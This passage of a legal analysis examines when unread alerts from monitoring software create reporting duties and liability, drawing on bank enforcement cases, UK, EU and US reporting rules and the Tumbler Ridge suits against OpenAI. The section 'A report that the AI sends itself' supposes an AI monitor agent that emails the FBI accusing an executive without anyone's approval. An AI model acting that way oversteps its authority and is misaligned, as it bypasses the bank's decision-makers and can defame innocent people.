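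The bank admitted 149 failures to report a suspicion on time, or at all. In 40 of these cases it had already identified a suspicious pattern, but its monitoring team's policy was not to report similar activity on the same account again within three months. In another 69, police had asked for account details during criminal investigations, and staff misunderstood what they had to do with information from the police. In 29 more, police had told the bank that two members of a criminal syndicate had opened accounts under false names. The agreed facts attribute the other 11 to isolated errors and give little further detail, but nothing suggests that an unread alert counted as a suspicion in any of the 149.

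The police cases are the most useful to a regulator because the bank admitted that it had formed suspicions in them, even though its staff believed they had nothing to report. A police request does not prove that a customer is a criminal, and an alert that is right 83% of the time might be better evidence. But people outside the bank sent the requests and emails, and the bank answered them. The alert about the chief operating officer came from the bank's own software, and no one at the bank did anything with it for 90 days.

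AUSTRAC dealt with late and missing alerts under provisions other than the duty to report suspicions. Most of the late reviews were delayed by two months or less, but one was delayed by 18 months. If that alert had itself been a suspicion, the bank would have missed its reporting deadline after three business days, and AUSTRAC could have added a reporting breach. The bank instead admitted breaching section 36 of the Australian Act, which requires banks to monitor their customers.

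The missing alerts resulted from a mistake in October 2012, when the bank merged data from two systems. The field showing whether an account was personal or commercial stayed blank for 778,370 accounts. Some of the monitoring rules depended on that field, so for up to three years the software did not always raise alerts on those accounts as intended. The bank found the error in June 2014 but took another 16 months to restore full monitoring. Nobody knows how many suspicious payments the bank missed. A duty that depends on suspicion was of little use to AUSTRAC, because without alerts staff were unlikely to suspect anyone. But the bank had failed to follow its own monitoring programme, which was a breach of the law under section 82.

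Commonwealth Bank's largest group of breaches did not depend on anyone's state of mind. Australian banks must report every cash transaction of A$10,000 or more within ten business days. Commonwealth Bank's software found such deposits at its new cash machines by searching for two transaction codes. In November 2012 the bank introduced a third code to fix an error message on its website, but nobody added it to the search. As a result, the bank filed 53,506 reports late. It noticed the problem only in August 2015, after AUSTRAC asked about two missing reports.

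| What the bank admitted | Extent | Did the breach require a suspicion? | Share of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reporting a repeated pattern | 40 occasions | Yes | A$55 million |
| Not reporting after police requests | 69 occasions | Yes | A$40 million |
| Not reporting false identities | 29 occasions | Yes | A$15 million |
| Other failures to report suspicions | 11 occasions | Yes | A$15 million |
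| Late reports of large cash transactions | 53,506 reports | No | A$125 million |
| Alerts not working as intended | 778,370 accounts | No | A$100 million |
| Poor monitoring of customers, including slow reviews of alerts | 80 customers | No | A$170 million |
| Not assessing and controlling the risks of the cash machines | 14 occasions | No | A$180 million |

Breaches that required the bank to have a suspicion account for A$125 million of the penalty, about 18% of the total. The penalty for the slow reviews alone is unknown, because the A$170 million for poor monitoring also covers other failings, such as letting customers use their accounts freely for 30 days after the bank had decided to close them.

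The case is good evidence of how a regulator thinks about unread alerts, but weak evidence of what a court would decide if the parties disagreed. The parties had negotiated the admissions and the penalty, and AUSTRAC had dropped other allegations that the bank denied. Yates gave judgment on the day of the hearing, without being asked to decide whether software could form a suspicion.

### Monitors that raise too few alerts

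A bank that never receives an alert can be liable too. In December 2021 the FCA, which regulates financial firms in the UK, fined HSBC £63.9 million over the software that monitored hundreds of millions of its transactions each month. For eight years, until March 2018, the bank had not properly checked whether the software looked for the right risks, whether its thresholds made sense, or whether its input data was complete.

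According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, HSBC had set some thresholds so badly that the software could hardly ever have detected the behaviour it was meant to detect. One customer's account showed unusual activity for more than two and a half years while he was in prison for smuggling cigarettes, and the software raised no alerts. HSBC breached the regulations by not having suitable policies for continuing to monitor its customers, so the FCA did not have to show that anyone at the bank suspected him.

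Breaking the same regulations can also be a crime. NatWest pleaded guilty in 2021 to failing to monitor a gold dealer that had deposited hundreds of millions of pounds, much of it in cash, and a judge fined the bank about £265 million. NatWest's software had recorded some of the cash deposits as cheques, which carry a lower risk of money laundering.

In 2018 U.S. Bank agreed to pay American authorities $613 million after prosecutors accused it of capping alerts at the number its analysts could handle, regardless of risk. The bank had also tested transactions just below its alert thresholds, and in one year between 30% and 80% of those its analysts reviewed led to reports of suspicious activity. The bank stopped the tests instead of lowering the thresholds and hiring more people.

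TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 in a case involving monitoring failures on a much larger scale, and agreed to pay American authorities about $3 billion. Over six years it had left about $18.3 trillion of transactions, 92% of the total by volume, outside its automated monitoring. The case concerned payments the software never examined more than slow analysts, so U.S. Bank's case is the closer warning for a bank considering raising its alert threshold to shorten the queue.

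### When victims of fraud sue the bank

Victims of a fraud often sue the fraudster's bank because the fraudster has spent the money. American courts do not let them sue under the Bank Secrecy Act, so they usually claim that the bank aided the fraud. In most states, they must then prove that the bank actually knew of the fraud and substantially helped it. Alerts are attractive evidence for the victims because they are dated and come from the bank itself.

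The main argument for the banks is that a warning of fraud is not knowledge of it. In *Lerner v. Fleet Bank* (2006), investors had lost money to a New York lawyer who repeatedly overdrew the accounts in which he held clients' funds. The federal appeals court accepted that the overdrafts might have alerted his banks to a problem, but not to his theft, so it dismissed the claim that they had aided his fraud. It allowed a negligence claim to continue, however, because repeated overdrafts on such accounts could oblige a bank to investigate.

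The warnings in *Lerner* were overdrafts, but the reasoning applies easily to software. An alert shows that a payment looked unusual, and most alerts from the cruder monitor concern innocent people. If nobody has read the alert, the victims' case is harder still, because no employee knew even of the warning.

Victims can answer that juries may infer knowledge from circumstances, and that a long series of alerts is very different from a single one. Scott Rothstein, a Florida lawyer who ran a Ponzi scheme, kept his law firm's accounts at TD Bank. FinCEN found in 2013 that the bank's software had repeatedly flagged his accounts over 18 months. In *Coquina Investments v. TD Bank* (2014), another federal appeals court upheld a $67 million verdict for investors who claimed that the bank had knowingly helped him.

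However, the investors had better evidence than the alerts, because a regional vice president of the bank had met investors and given them false assurances about Rothstein's accounts. The alerts could make it harder to believe the bank was ignorant, but the verdict does not show that they would have been enough alone. Neither appeal decided whether an unopened alert could count as actual knowledge.

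Victims may also struggle to find out what happened to an alert. American law forbids a bank to reveal whether it filed a suspicious activity report. This secrecy does not cover ordinary payment records, but courts have disagreed about which internal records of a bank's review it covers. An investor might therefore learn that $2 million passed through an account in a week without finding out that an analyst had called it suspicious.

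### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

Claimants now use similar arguments against OpenAI, whose software flagged a user. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed two family members and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that victims and their families are suing OpenAI in California for negligence because it did not tell the police about her conversations with ChatGPT. In a March lawsuit, the parents of a critically wounded girl had already alleged that OpenAI knew of a planned mass attack (Fortune, 2026).

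OpenAI agrees that its software detected the account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. One complaint says the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning", according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The two sides disagree about what happened next. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the account then went to human review. The company banned it but did not identify "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for going to the police. The complaint alleges that a safety team urged managers to notify the authorities, but that the company's leaders chose only to deactivate the account (Michigan Public, 2026).

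OpenAI staff read the alert in this case. If the complaint is right, the claimants can rely on what the safety team believed and do not need to argue that software knew anything. If OpenAI is right, its reviewers saw the conversations and judged them less dangerous than they were. O'Leary said the company had since made its criteria more flexible and would now refer the same account to the police. The claimants will want to use that as an admission, but a company can improve its criteria without having been negligent before.

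Van Rootselaar also opened a second account after the ban. OpenAI has a system for finding banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. If no software flagged the account, the claimants would have to argue that OpenAI should have had a better system. If the company's logs contain an unopened alert about it, a court might have to decide whether that alert gave OpenAI knowledge.

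Knowledge also matters less here than in a bank's case, because the claim is for negligence, not breach of a duty to report. The claimants must first show that OpenAI had a duty to protect people who were not its users. In the best-known Californian precedent, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim if the therapist determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient is seriously dangerous. A court could extend this duty to a company that reviews its users' conversations for threats, but a chatbot company's relationship with a user is very different from a therapist's with a patient. If a court did extend it, the claimants could rely on the words "should have" for any alert that staff had missed.

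Thirty more people sued OpenAI, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. OpenAI wants courts in British Columbia to hear them. It argues that the witnesses and much of the evidence are there, beyond the reach of a Californian court's orders, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). Weichel had counted dozens of motions asking for this by 18 September 2026. A court could rule on them without deciding what OpenAI knew, because they concern where the cases belong.

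### Whether liability punishes careful monitoring

The usual objection to liability for unread alerts is that it punishes companies for looking for problems. Suppose two banks can each read 2,000 alerts. The first runs the cruder monitor, which raises 5,085 alerts, 90 of them correct. Its analysts read the 2,000 with the highest scores and find 70 wrongful payments. The second bank runs the same monitor with a higher threshold, so it raises only those 2,000 alerts, and its analysts find the same 70 payments. Both banks miss the other 20, but the first has alerts about them among the 3,085 unread in its records, while the second has no unread alerts. If unread alerts create liability, the first bank is worse off only because it kept a fuller record.

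Regulators can reply that the second bank could be penalized too. HSBC paid penalties for thresholds that missed too much, and U.S. Bank for limiting its alerts to what its staff could handle. Commonwealth Bank paid A$100 million for alerts that were missing or late. A company with a duty to monitor that turns down its software to avoid one breach commits another. The first bank could also sample its 3,085 unread alerts, estimate that about 20 are right, and decide whether finding them is worth the cost of more analysts.

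This reply is convincing for a bank that does less monitoring than the law requires, but less so for one that does more. The amount of monitoring required depends on risk, and banks do not have to use the most sensitive software available. AUSTRAC's *Transaction monitoring*, its guidance on the law before 31 March 2026, told businesses to put appropriate resources into reviewing alerts and to handle them in order of risk, but did not require them to review every alert immediately. A regulator who follows that approach would ask why a strong alert about a senior executive waited 90 days, and would have much less reason to punish the first bank for leaving its weakest alerts until last.

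The objection is strongest where a company has no duty to monitor. Google does not have to search for illegal images, and a company that voluntarily scanned its users' conversations could stop. If a court held that every automated flag gave such a company knowledge of danger, the easiest response might be to flag less. A court could reduce that risk by judging how sensibly the company handled its flags, but a company that had never scanned would still be in a stronger position than one that scanned but responded slowly.

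### FinCEN's 2026 proposal

A proposed American rule would make regulators more tolerant of isolated failures. According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), issued in April, if a bank had properly established an anti-money-laundering programme, the bureau would generally take enforcement action over it only for a "significant or systemic failure" to maintain it. The regulators that examine banks on FinCEN's behalf would have to apply the same test before taking significant supervisory action and, except in urgent cases, give FinCEN's director at least 30 days' notice.

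If analysts normally reviewed alerts within a week and one alert was missed, the failure would not be systemic, but it might still be significant if the alert concerned the chief operating officer. A 90-day queue would be a systemic failure on almost any reading. The protection also depends on having established a suitable programme, which includes giving more attention to higher risks. A bank that set its alert thresholds to match its staff numbers might fail that requirement, however well it maintained the programme.

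FinCEN's director would also consider whether a bank uses innovative tools, such as AI, that demonstrate its programme's effectiveness. This partly answers the objection that liability penalises banks for monitoring carefully, because a better monitoring tool would count in a bank's favour. But a bank that bought an excellent tool and left its alerts unread would have trouble showing that the tool made its programme effective.

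FinCEN (2026) took comments on the proposal until 9 June 2026, and banks must follow the existing programme rules until a final version takes effect. Even then, the bank could still have to file a report about the officer, because the amendments would apply to the programme rules and the duty to report suspicious transactions is in a separate regulation. FinCEN's policy of restraint would not bind investors who sued the bank, and the fact sheet does not extend it to criminal prosecutors.

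## Who has to make the report

Only a legal person can have a duty to report, so the AI monitor has none, however accurate its alert about the chief operating officer. The duty may fall on the bank, the analysts who handle the alert, the reporting officer, or several of them. American law puts it mainly on the bank, while under British law individual members of staff can also be imprisoned for failing to report.

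### Duties on the bank and on its staff

FinCEN's regulation in the eCFR, the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires "every bank" to file reports. The duty belongs to the bank, so an American analyst who reads the alert on day 14 and does nothing has not broken a filing duty of her own. She may still face supervisory action if she works for a national bank. The eCFR's *Suspicious Activity Report*, the rule for those banks, allows regulators to take such action over a missing report against the bank and its directors, officers, employees and agents.

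In Britain, section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 applies to each bank employee personally, and section 331 applies to the reporting officer. Both offences carry up to five years in prison. Section 332 creates a similar offence for reporting officers at businesses outside the regulated sector, such as a furniture maker that has chosen to appoint one, but it applies only if they actually know of or suspect money laundering.

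The two models differ when an alert goes unread. The American duty can bind the bank on day 0 if the bank then has reason to suspect the officer, even though no employee has yet done anything wrong. Personal duties give staff a much stronger reason to speak up but have no effect until the information reaches somebody.

The law firm Kingsley Napley wrote in *Will the CPS' decision to update its guidance mean an increase* (2021) that British prosecutors had seldom used section 330. That year the Crown Prosecution Service issued guidance saying it could charge someone under the section even if it lacked the evidence to show that anyone had planned or carried out money laundering. The firm thought more prosecutions might follow. On the prosecutors' reading, an analyst who ignored the alert could not defend herself by saying that nobody had proved a case against the chief operating officer.

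### What changes for the analyst on day 14

On day 0 the alert is in a shared queue, and the first analyst probably has no duty because the information has not come to her. On day 14 she opens it. The alert names the officer, so she can identify the person concerned, which is another condition of the offence. If she suspects him of money laundering, or if the invoices and messages would make a reasonable person suspicious, she must report "as soon as is practicable" to the bank's reporting officer or directly to the National Crime Agency.

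Referring the alert to the second analyst may not be enough. Under section 330, an internal disclosure counts only if it goes to a person the employer has nominated to receive such disclosures. Suppose the first analyst refers the alert on day 14, and the reporting officer hears nothing until the second analyst finishes on day 30. The first analyst may have committed an offence in the meantime, even though she followed the bank's procedures. If prosecuted, she could plausibly argue that following them was a reasonable excuse, or that the second analyst was part of the bank's official route to the reporting officer.

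She also cannot meet her duty by typing her suspicion into an AI reviewer that deals with it alone, because the bank has to nominate "a person" and software is not one. A form that software passes on to the reporting officer should be fine, since he then receives the report himself.

Since February 2026, section 330 has included an exception for information that a bank obtains only by complying with an eligibility verification notice, which the government uses to find people who may not qualify for the benefits they receive. An employee commits no offence by failing to report if, without that information, she would have had neither a suspicion nor grounds for one. The exception suggests that Parliament thought the results of a bulk search could otherwise oblige staff to report. Parliament made no such exception for alerts from a bank's own monitor, so an alert can presumably oblige an employee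 to report once it reaches her.

### Whose suspicion counted in *Shah*

In the 2012 trial, Mr Justice Supperstone had to decide whose suspicion counted as the bank's. Shah was a customer of HSBC Private Bank (UK) Limited, but Michael Wigley, who had reported him, worked for a different company in the group, HSBC Bank plc. Nobody could produce a document appointing Wigley as the private bank's reporting officer. Wigley's superior, who had delegated the job to him, agreed under cross-examination that "technically" Wigley was not the nominated officer, because the private bank itself had not nominated him.

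Shah's lawyers argued that the suspicion had to be held by the people who controlled the decision to pay, who they said were the private bank's own relationship and compliance staff. The judge disagreed because Wigley was the reporting officer in practice, everyone concerned treated him as such, and he alone decided whether to report. His suspicion therefore counted as the bank's, and Shah lost.

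HSBC had offered three legal routes to that result: Wigley was the bank's directing mind for this purpose, he was its agent, or the contract with Shah impliedly made his state of mind the bank's. Supperstone said the choice of route did not matter. The decision is good authority that the suspicion of the person in charge of reporting can be the bank's, whichever company in the group pays that person. It doesn't help much with anyone else's suspicion. Shah was suing over delayed payments, so HSBC needed only one person whose suspicion counted, and the judge did not have to decide whether the bank would have suspected nothing if Wigley had been absent. A prosecutor could still argue that the invented bank suspected its chief operating officer on day 14, through the first analyst, rather than only once the reporting officer agreed with her.

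HSBC could have avoided much of this dispute by formally appointing its reporting officer for every group company that needed one, as CMS Law-Now's *Banks' obligations to customers are subject to money laundering reporting requirements* (2012) advised banking groups to do.

The bank also nearly failed to prove that it had any suspicion. Wigley had kept no record of his reasons. HSBC later gave nine, but his report to the authorities mentioned only three. He accepted that he would probably not have suspected Shah on those three alone. He gave evidence over six days, and the judge believed that he had considered other things too.

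### When software takes over the first stages

Wigley was the third to form a suspicion. Someone in the team that looked after Shah's account suspected first, the compliance department considered and confirmed that suspicion, and Wigley then made up his own mind. A bank could replace the first two stages with software, so that an AI monitor raises the concern, an AI reviewer supports it, and the reporting officer is the first human to look at it.

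If a customer sued that bank over a delayed payment, the bank could probably still prove its suspicion. The Court of Appeal had indicated in 2011 that HSBC need call only its reporting officer as a witness, and Supperstone relied on Wigley having formed an independent suspicion from the facts he knew. The argument about computer-generated suspicion would not arise, provided the bank's officer had also formed an independent suspicion and not merely approved the software's recommendation.

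But the officer would have less to rely on. Wigley counted the first employee's suspicion among his reasons because it came from a team that knew the customer, rather than from a clerk who did not. He also said he would not let suspicions lower down the chain influence him unless he knew the facts behind them. An officer who treated software the same way would want to see the invoices and messages, and would give little weight to a score of 0.83 or to the AI reviewer's agreement with it.

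People also fail to pass on information. Shah had told HSBC that he was moving $28 million temporarily because someone had tried to get into his account in Geneva. Wigley found this implausible. Shah's account manager had checked the story with the Geneva bank and told a colleague so by telephone on the day of the report, but nobody told Wigley. He accepted that knowing this might have affected his view. Software that searched the bank's recorded calls might have found the conversation and put it in his file.

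Volume is a more serious worry. Wigley's office received about 10,000 internal reports a year and sent about 4,500 of them to the authorities. Over 250 working days, that is 40 reports a day, so one officer reading them all would have 12 minutes for each in an eight-hour day. If the cruder monitor's 5,085 alerts a year also went straight to that officer, the time would fall to about eight minutes. The alerts would also be much weaker than the staff reports, because the office sent on 45% of the reports from HSBC's staff, whereas only 1.8% of the alerts are right.

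Software would also replace two people who each had a personal reason to act. An employee who forms the first suspicion must report it or risk prosecution, and so must a compliance colleague who comes to share it. If software does both jobs, nobody at the bank faces that risk until the reporting officer opens the file. Even then, he may fall under section 330 instead of section 331, because no employee has made a disclosure to him. A disclosure to "a nominated officer" satisfies section 330, but a court is unlikely to agree that he could comply by reporting to himself.

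### Vendors and other outsiders

A bank that pays a vendor to run the monitor keeps its duty to report. If the vendor's staff also review alerts, their conclusions may start the bank's deadline. Suppose an American vendor's analyst decides on day 3 that the payments to the supplier are suspicious. If the vendor is acting as the bank's agent, a regulator could argue that the 30 days began then. The regulator could draw an analogy with FinCEN's example, in which a junior analyst's conclusion was enough. On that view, the report would be due on day 33, perhaps before anyone at the bank had seen the alert.

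The British duties fit a vendor's analyst badly. Section 330 covers information that comes to a person in the course of a business in the regulated sector, and a software company may not be in that sector, although a prosecutor could argue that she was doing the bank's business. If the section applies to her, an internal report must go to someone nominated by her own employer, the vendor. Telling the bank's reporting officer would satisfy the section only if the vendor had also nominated him. Otherwise she would have to report to the National Crime Agency.

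Under European data protection law, a processor is a company that handles personal data on behalf of another, called the controller. Article 33(2) of the GDPR requires a processor that becomes aware of a breach to tell the controller "without undue delay". Regulators consider the controller aware, in principle, once the processor has told it, so its 72 hours to report the breach start then. Suppose a monitor run by a bank's vendor detects stolen customer records on Friday night, the vendor's engineer reads the alert on Monday, and she telephones the bank at noon on Tuesday. The bank has until noon on Friday to report, regardless of the vendor's delay.

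That seems generous to the bank, but a controller that learns of a breach from its processor seems to get no time to investigate before regulators consider it aware, even if the processor has investigated badly. A controller that detects a possible breach itself may investigate briefly first. The vendor doesn't have to assess the risk to customers, so the bank has to do that within its 72 hours. The vendor may notify the regulator on the bank's behalf if the two companies agree, but the bank remains legally responsible.

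In American health law, a business associate is an outside company that handles patient data for a hospital or insurer. Under the eCFR's *Notification by a business associate* (2009), it must tell the hospital of a breach without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering it, with discovery judged by the same diligence standard that applies to the hospital. Under the Federal Register's *Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules* (2013), the hospital's own 60-day period begins when the business associate discovers the breach if the business associate is the hospital's agent, and otherwise when the business associate tells the hospital.

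A hospital's deadline can be much earlier if its vendor is an agent rather than an independent contractor. Suppose that a vendor's monitor flags a nurse's snooping on day 0, a diligent employee of the vendor would have read the alert by day 3, and the vendor tells the hospital on day 50. If the vendor is an agent, the hospital must notify patients by day 63, 13 days after hearing from the vendor. If the vendor is an independent contractor, the hospital has until day 110. Some hospitals and insurers objected that they could lose most of their time before hearing anything, but the health department kept the rule because it thought an agent's knowledge should count like an employee's. The department told them to settle the timing of notices in their contracts.

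According to the Federal Register, a hospital's reporting period begins when it knows of the incident, even if it is not yet clear that the incident legally counts as a breach. A bank's 30 days, by contrast, start when it makes a determination. The hospital's period therefore keeps running while it and the vendor disagree about whether the incident is a breach.

The EU's AI Act requires the user of a high-risk AI system to report problems to its maker. Suppose an employer (the "deployer") uses such a system to sort job applications, and a separate monitor alerts it that the system rejects almost everyone over 50. Under Article 26, if the employer has identified a serious incident, which can include a breach of equality law, it must immediately inform the system's maker (the "provider"), then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it only has reason to think the system poses a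 risk, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using the system. Providers must give deployers instructions that cover the system's known risks.

The start of the provider's own deadline is less clear. Article 73's usual 15-day limit runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. On the natural reading, the deployer's awareness matters when the deployer has to report because it cannot reach the provider. A regulator could instead decide that the deployer's awareness also starts the provider's 15 days. That would be harsh on a provider whose deployer waited two weeks to call, and the deployer's duty to inform the provider immediately would make more sense if that notice started the period.

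| Outsider | What the outsider must do | When the other company's period starts |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor reviewing alerts for a US bank | Whatever its contract requires | When the bank determines that the matter is suspicious, or arguably when the vendor does, if it is the bank's agent |
| Processor under the GDPR | Tell the controller without undue delay | When the processor tells the controller |
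| US business associate that is the hospital's agent | Tell the hospital within 60 days at most | When the business associate discovers the breach, or should have |
| US business associate that is not an agent | Tell the hospital within 60 days at most | When the business associate tells the hospital |
| Deployer of a high-risk AI system in the EU | Tell the provider immediately of a serious incident | Probably when the provider learns of the incident, though the wording leaves some doubt |

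### When the alert names an executive

In the United States, whenever a national bank files a suspicious activity report, its managers must promptly tell the board of directors or a committee the board has chosen. If the suspect is a director or executive officer, the eCFR forbids the bank to tell that person and requires it to tell every director who is not a suspect. The FFIEC adds that staff should ignore any internal policy that would bring the report to the suspect's attention, record that they did so, and inform senior people who are not involved.

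These rules apply to reports the bank has filed and don't settle who should open the alert on day 0. The reasons for keeping the chief operating officer out are stronger at that stage, because if he hears of the alert before anyone has copied the evidence, he could delete his messages or persuade an analyst to close the case. That risk remains even if the adverse-interest exception stops his knowledge from counting as the bank's.

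The reporting officer is the obvious person to receive the alert instead, unless he works under the chief operating officer. In that case it should go to a director with no connection to the payments, such as the chair of the board's audit committee, which oversees the bank's accounts and controls. The bank's chief lawyer is another possibility, although someone who works with the chief operating officer every day may find it hard to investigate him. Few people should know for now, because the alert may be false and the bank has no duty to tell all the directors who are not under suspicion until it files a report.

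If the alert is about the reporting officer himself, a British analyst can disclose it directly to the National Crime Agency under section 330. An American analyst has no duty to file a report, but she can go to the authorities, and federal law protects employees as well as banks from being sued for doing so.

### A report that the AI sends itself

An AI monitor that works as an agent may be able to send email or use the bank's filing account. Suppose that on day 0, without anyone's approval, it emails the invoices to the FBI and accuses the chief operating officer of fraud.

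The email would not fulfill the bank's duty. FFIEC tells banks to file through FinCEN's electronic system, even if they have already notified law enforcement another way. The bank's own report would still be due on day 60. In Britain, too, an analyst who suspected the officer on day 14 would have to make her own disclosure, because liability under section 330 depends on whether she made one.

The question is harder if the agent uses the bank's account to complete the proper form. The OCC has allowed a bank to automate some reports, but that bank had decided in advance which alerts would lead to them, and here nobody has made that decision. The authorities might not notice that. Commenters asked the US health department to put access controls on its online breach form, in case someone filed a false report without a hospital's knowledge. The department declined in 2013 because it had received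 no such report in more than three years, and said it already checked with the hospital before publishing details of large breaches. It promised to reconsider if circumstances changed, and agents that can fill in forms may be such a change.

Whether the report is legally the bank's own disclosure matters most if the officer is innocent and sues. The American safe harbor protects a bank and its "directors, officers, employees, and agents" from liability to anyone for disclosing a possible crime to the appropriate authorities. According to FFIEC, it applies even to reports that do not follow the official filing instructions, so using email does not forfeit the protection. The AI is not on the list, but it needs no protection because nobody can sue it, whereas the bank can be sued and does need it.

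There is a good argument that the bank made the disclosure, since it chose the software, gave it the evidence and connected it to the outside world. A court that treats software as its owner's instrument, as the judges did in *Bockhorst*, would probably treat the email as the bank's. The opposing argument is that disclosing something means deciding to tell somebody, and no one with authority at the bank had decided to tell the FBI. That argument would be strong if an employee had stolen the file and sent it for her own reasons, but it is weaker when the only actor is the bank's own software.

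To win a defamation claim, the officer must show that the bank is responsible for publishing the accusation. He may therefore also defeat his own claim by arguing that the email was not the bank's act, since he would then have sued the wrong defendant. But if the bank is responsible because the email was its own disclosure, the safe harbor should protect it. He would do better to claim that the bank was negligent in letting unreliable software send accusations. The bank could answer that the safe harbor covers liability under any law, but only if it accepted the disclosure as its own. A bank that says its AI acted alone therefore risks losing this defense.

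American appeals courts have disagreed about whether the safe harbor requires good faith, which could decide such a case. In *Lopez v. First Union* (1997), the court in Atlanta limited the safe harbor to banks with a good-faith suspicion that someone may have broken the law. In *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999), the court in New York found no good-faith requirement in the statute. Under *Lee*, it should not matter that nobody at the bank had read the alert, but under *Lopez* the bank would have to point to a good-faith suspicion on day 0, when no employee had heard of the supplier. No court appears to have ruled on a report that software sent without permission.

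The safe harbor covers only disclosures to the authorities. If the agent also writes to a newspaper, the bank is not protected for that disclosure and may have broken the secrecy rules. Under the eCFR, a bank and its directors, officers, employees and agents may not reveal a suspicious activity report. The email to the FBI is lawful because the rule permits disclosure to law enforcement. Copying it to the chief operating officer might not be lawful if it mentioned a report that the bank had filed.

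The bank would be responsible for that breach, since the prohibition applies to it directly and is not limited to disclosures that an employee chose to make. A vendor that ran the software as the bank's agent might be responsible too. The engineer who connected the AI agent to the email system is less likely to be held responsible, because she disclosed nothing herself, although regulators would ask who had approved the connection. FFIEC expects a bank's internal controls to minimize the risk of disclosure, and treats the absence of a report as confidential too. An AI agent could therefore cause a breach even by assuring a worried supplier that the bank has not reported it.

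## Designing the route from alert to decision

The alert about the chief operating officer waited 14 days because it went into a shared queue and nobody had a deadline for opening it. The bank could have fixed both problems before it switched the monitor on. Whoever designs the process has to make several choices in advance, and most of them involve trade-offs.

### Listing the duties

The designer should begin with a list of every reporting duty that an alert could trigger. Each entry should include the exact wording of the trigger, the people whose state of mind counts, the event that starts the deadline and the person who must file. One alert can fall under several entries. The payments to the supplier, for example, might be reportable in the United States both as suspicious transactions and as a crime by an insider. Where the law is unclear, as it is on awareness under the GDPR, the designer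 should note this in the entry and give the earliest date that a regulator could plausibly argue for.

A bank that works in several countries would do better to open every alert in time to meet the shortest deadline, and use each law's own trigger to decide whether to report, than to apply one strict standard everywhere. A single standard is easier to teach, and analysts don't have to work out which law applies. But the laws are strict in different ways. English law has a low threshold for suspicion and Australian law has a short deadline, so a bank that combined them would be reporting weak suspicions everywhere within three business days.

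### Choosing who receives each alert

FFIEC expects a bank's procedures to identify the person or department responsible for each stage, from the first alert to the filed report. A named person is safer than a department, because everyone in a department can assume that a colleague has opened the alert. In Britain a named recipient may acquire a personal duty to report sooner than anyone would with a shared queue. That is a poor reason to keep the queue, because it postpones the duty only by keeping the information from everybody, and a prosecutor could say that this was its purpose.

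Sending each alert to many people makes it harder for one of them to suppress it, and keeps the process going when someone is ill. But it also spreads an unproven accusation around the office and makes a leak to the suspect more likely. A court might attribute each additional reader's knowledge to the bank, and a lawyer might later question that reader about what they thought. A recipient and a substitute are usually enough, with the substitute automatically getting any alert that the recipient hasn't opened within a working day.

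The software should check for conflicts of interest before it shows the alert to anyone. It can compare the people named in the alert with the recipient, the substitute and the managers of both, and use a separate route if it finds a match. It also has to account for people who can read the queue without being recipients. A chief operating officer often runs the IT department, and the administrators who report to that officer may be able to open any file in the system. If an alert names no suspect but points to the payments department, it should go to someone outside that department.

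US law also limits where a bank's responsible people can work. FinCEN notes in its 2026 proposal that the statute requires "persons in the United States" to carry out the duty to run an anti-money-laundering programme. According to FinCEN's fact sheet, the compliance officer would have to be in the country, but staff abroad could still do some of the work. A bank whose analysts are all overseas therefore needs someone in the United States with the authority to take over an alert.

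### Choosing how many alerts to raise

Suppose the monitor checks 20,000 items a month, 20 of them wrongful, and that reviewing an alert takes 30 minutes. Setting A catches 90% of the wrongful items and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent ones. Setting B catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.5%. The number of alerts is:

A: 0.90 × 20 + 0.05 × 19,980 = 18 + 999 = 1,017

B: 0.70 × 20 + 0.005 × 19,980 = 14 + 100 = 114

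The bank could also use both settings. Suppose 2,000 of the items are riskier than the rest, perhaps because an executive approved them or the supplier is new, and 10 of the 20 wrongful items are among them. If each setting works equally well on both groups, the bank can apply A to the riskier items and B to the others.

| Setting | Alerts a month | Correct | False | Wrongful items missed | Hours of review |
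|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,017 | 18 | 999 | 2 | 509 |
| B | 114 | 14 | 100 | 6 | 57 |
| A for riskier items, B for the rest | 205 | 16 | 189 | 4 | 103 |

A finds four more wrongful items a month than B and takes about 452 more hours, or 113 for each additional item. The mixed approach finds two more than B and takes 23 more hours for each. Unless the bank has spare analysts, it should probably start with the mixed approach.

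A misses 24 items a year and B misses 72, and the authorities are unlikely to receive reports of them. Not every miss breaches a reporting duty, because some duties apply only when there is an actual suspicion.

Setting A is much harder on innocent employees. If 2,000 employees handle these items, each would be the subject of about six false alerts a year on average under A, and fewer than one under B. Most employees would never hear of these alerts. But if analysts wrongly believed even 1% of them, ten innocent people would come under suspicion every month under A, compared with one under B.

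Setting A seems the safer choice if someone later accuses the bank of choosing not to look for wrongdoing, but only if the bank has enough analysts to review the alerts. Two analysts working 150 hours each a month could review 600 of the 1,017 alerts. If they reviewed alerts in order of arrival, they would find about 11 of the wrongful items, compared with 14 under Setting B, and leave 417 alerts unread each month. Reviewing the highest-scoring alerts first would be much better.

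A bank that chooses B needs a good record of why. Its managers know, from the test that produced these percentages, that B misses six wrongful items a month. A regulator could call the choice reckless if the only recorded reason was that the bank had half an analyst, although general knowledge of this kind isn't wilful blindness about any particular payment. A stronger record would show what A would have cost, what the bank did with the time instead, and how it keeps checking what B misses. For example, it could review 100 of the items each month that A would flag and B would not. On these figures it would find about five wrongful items a year, and it would have to reconsider its choice if it found 20.

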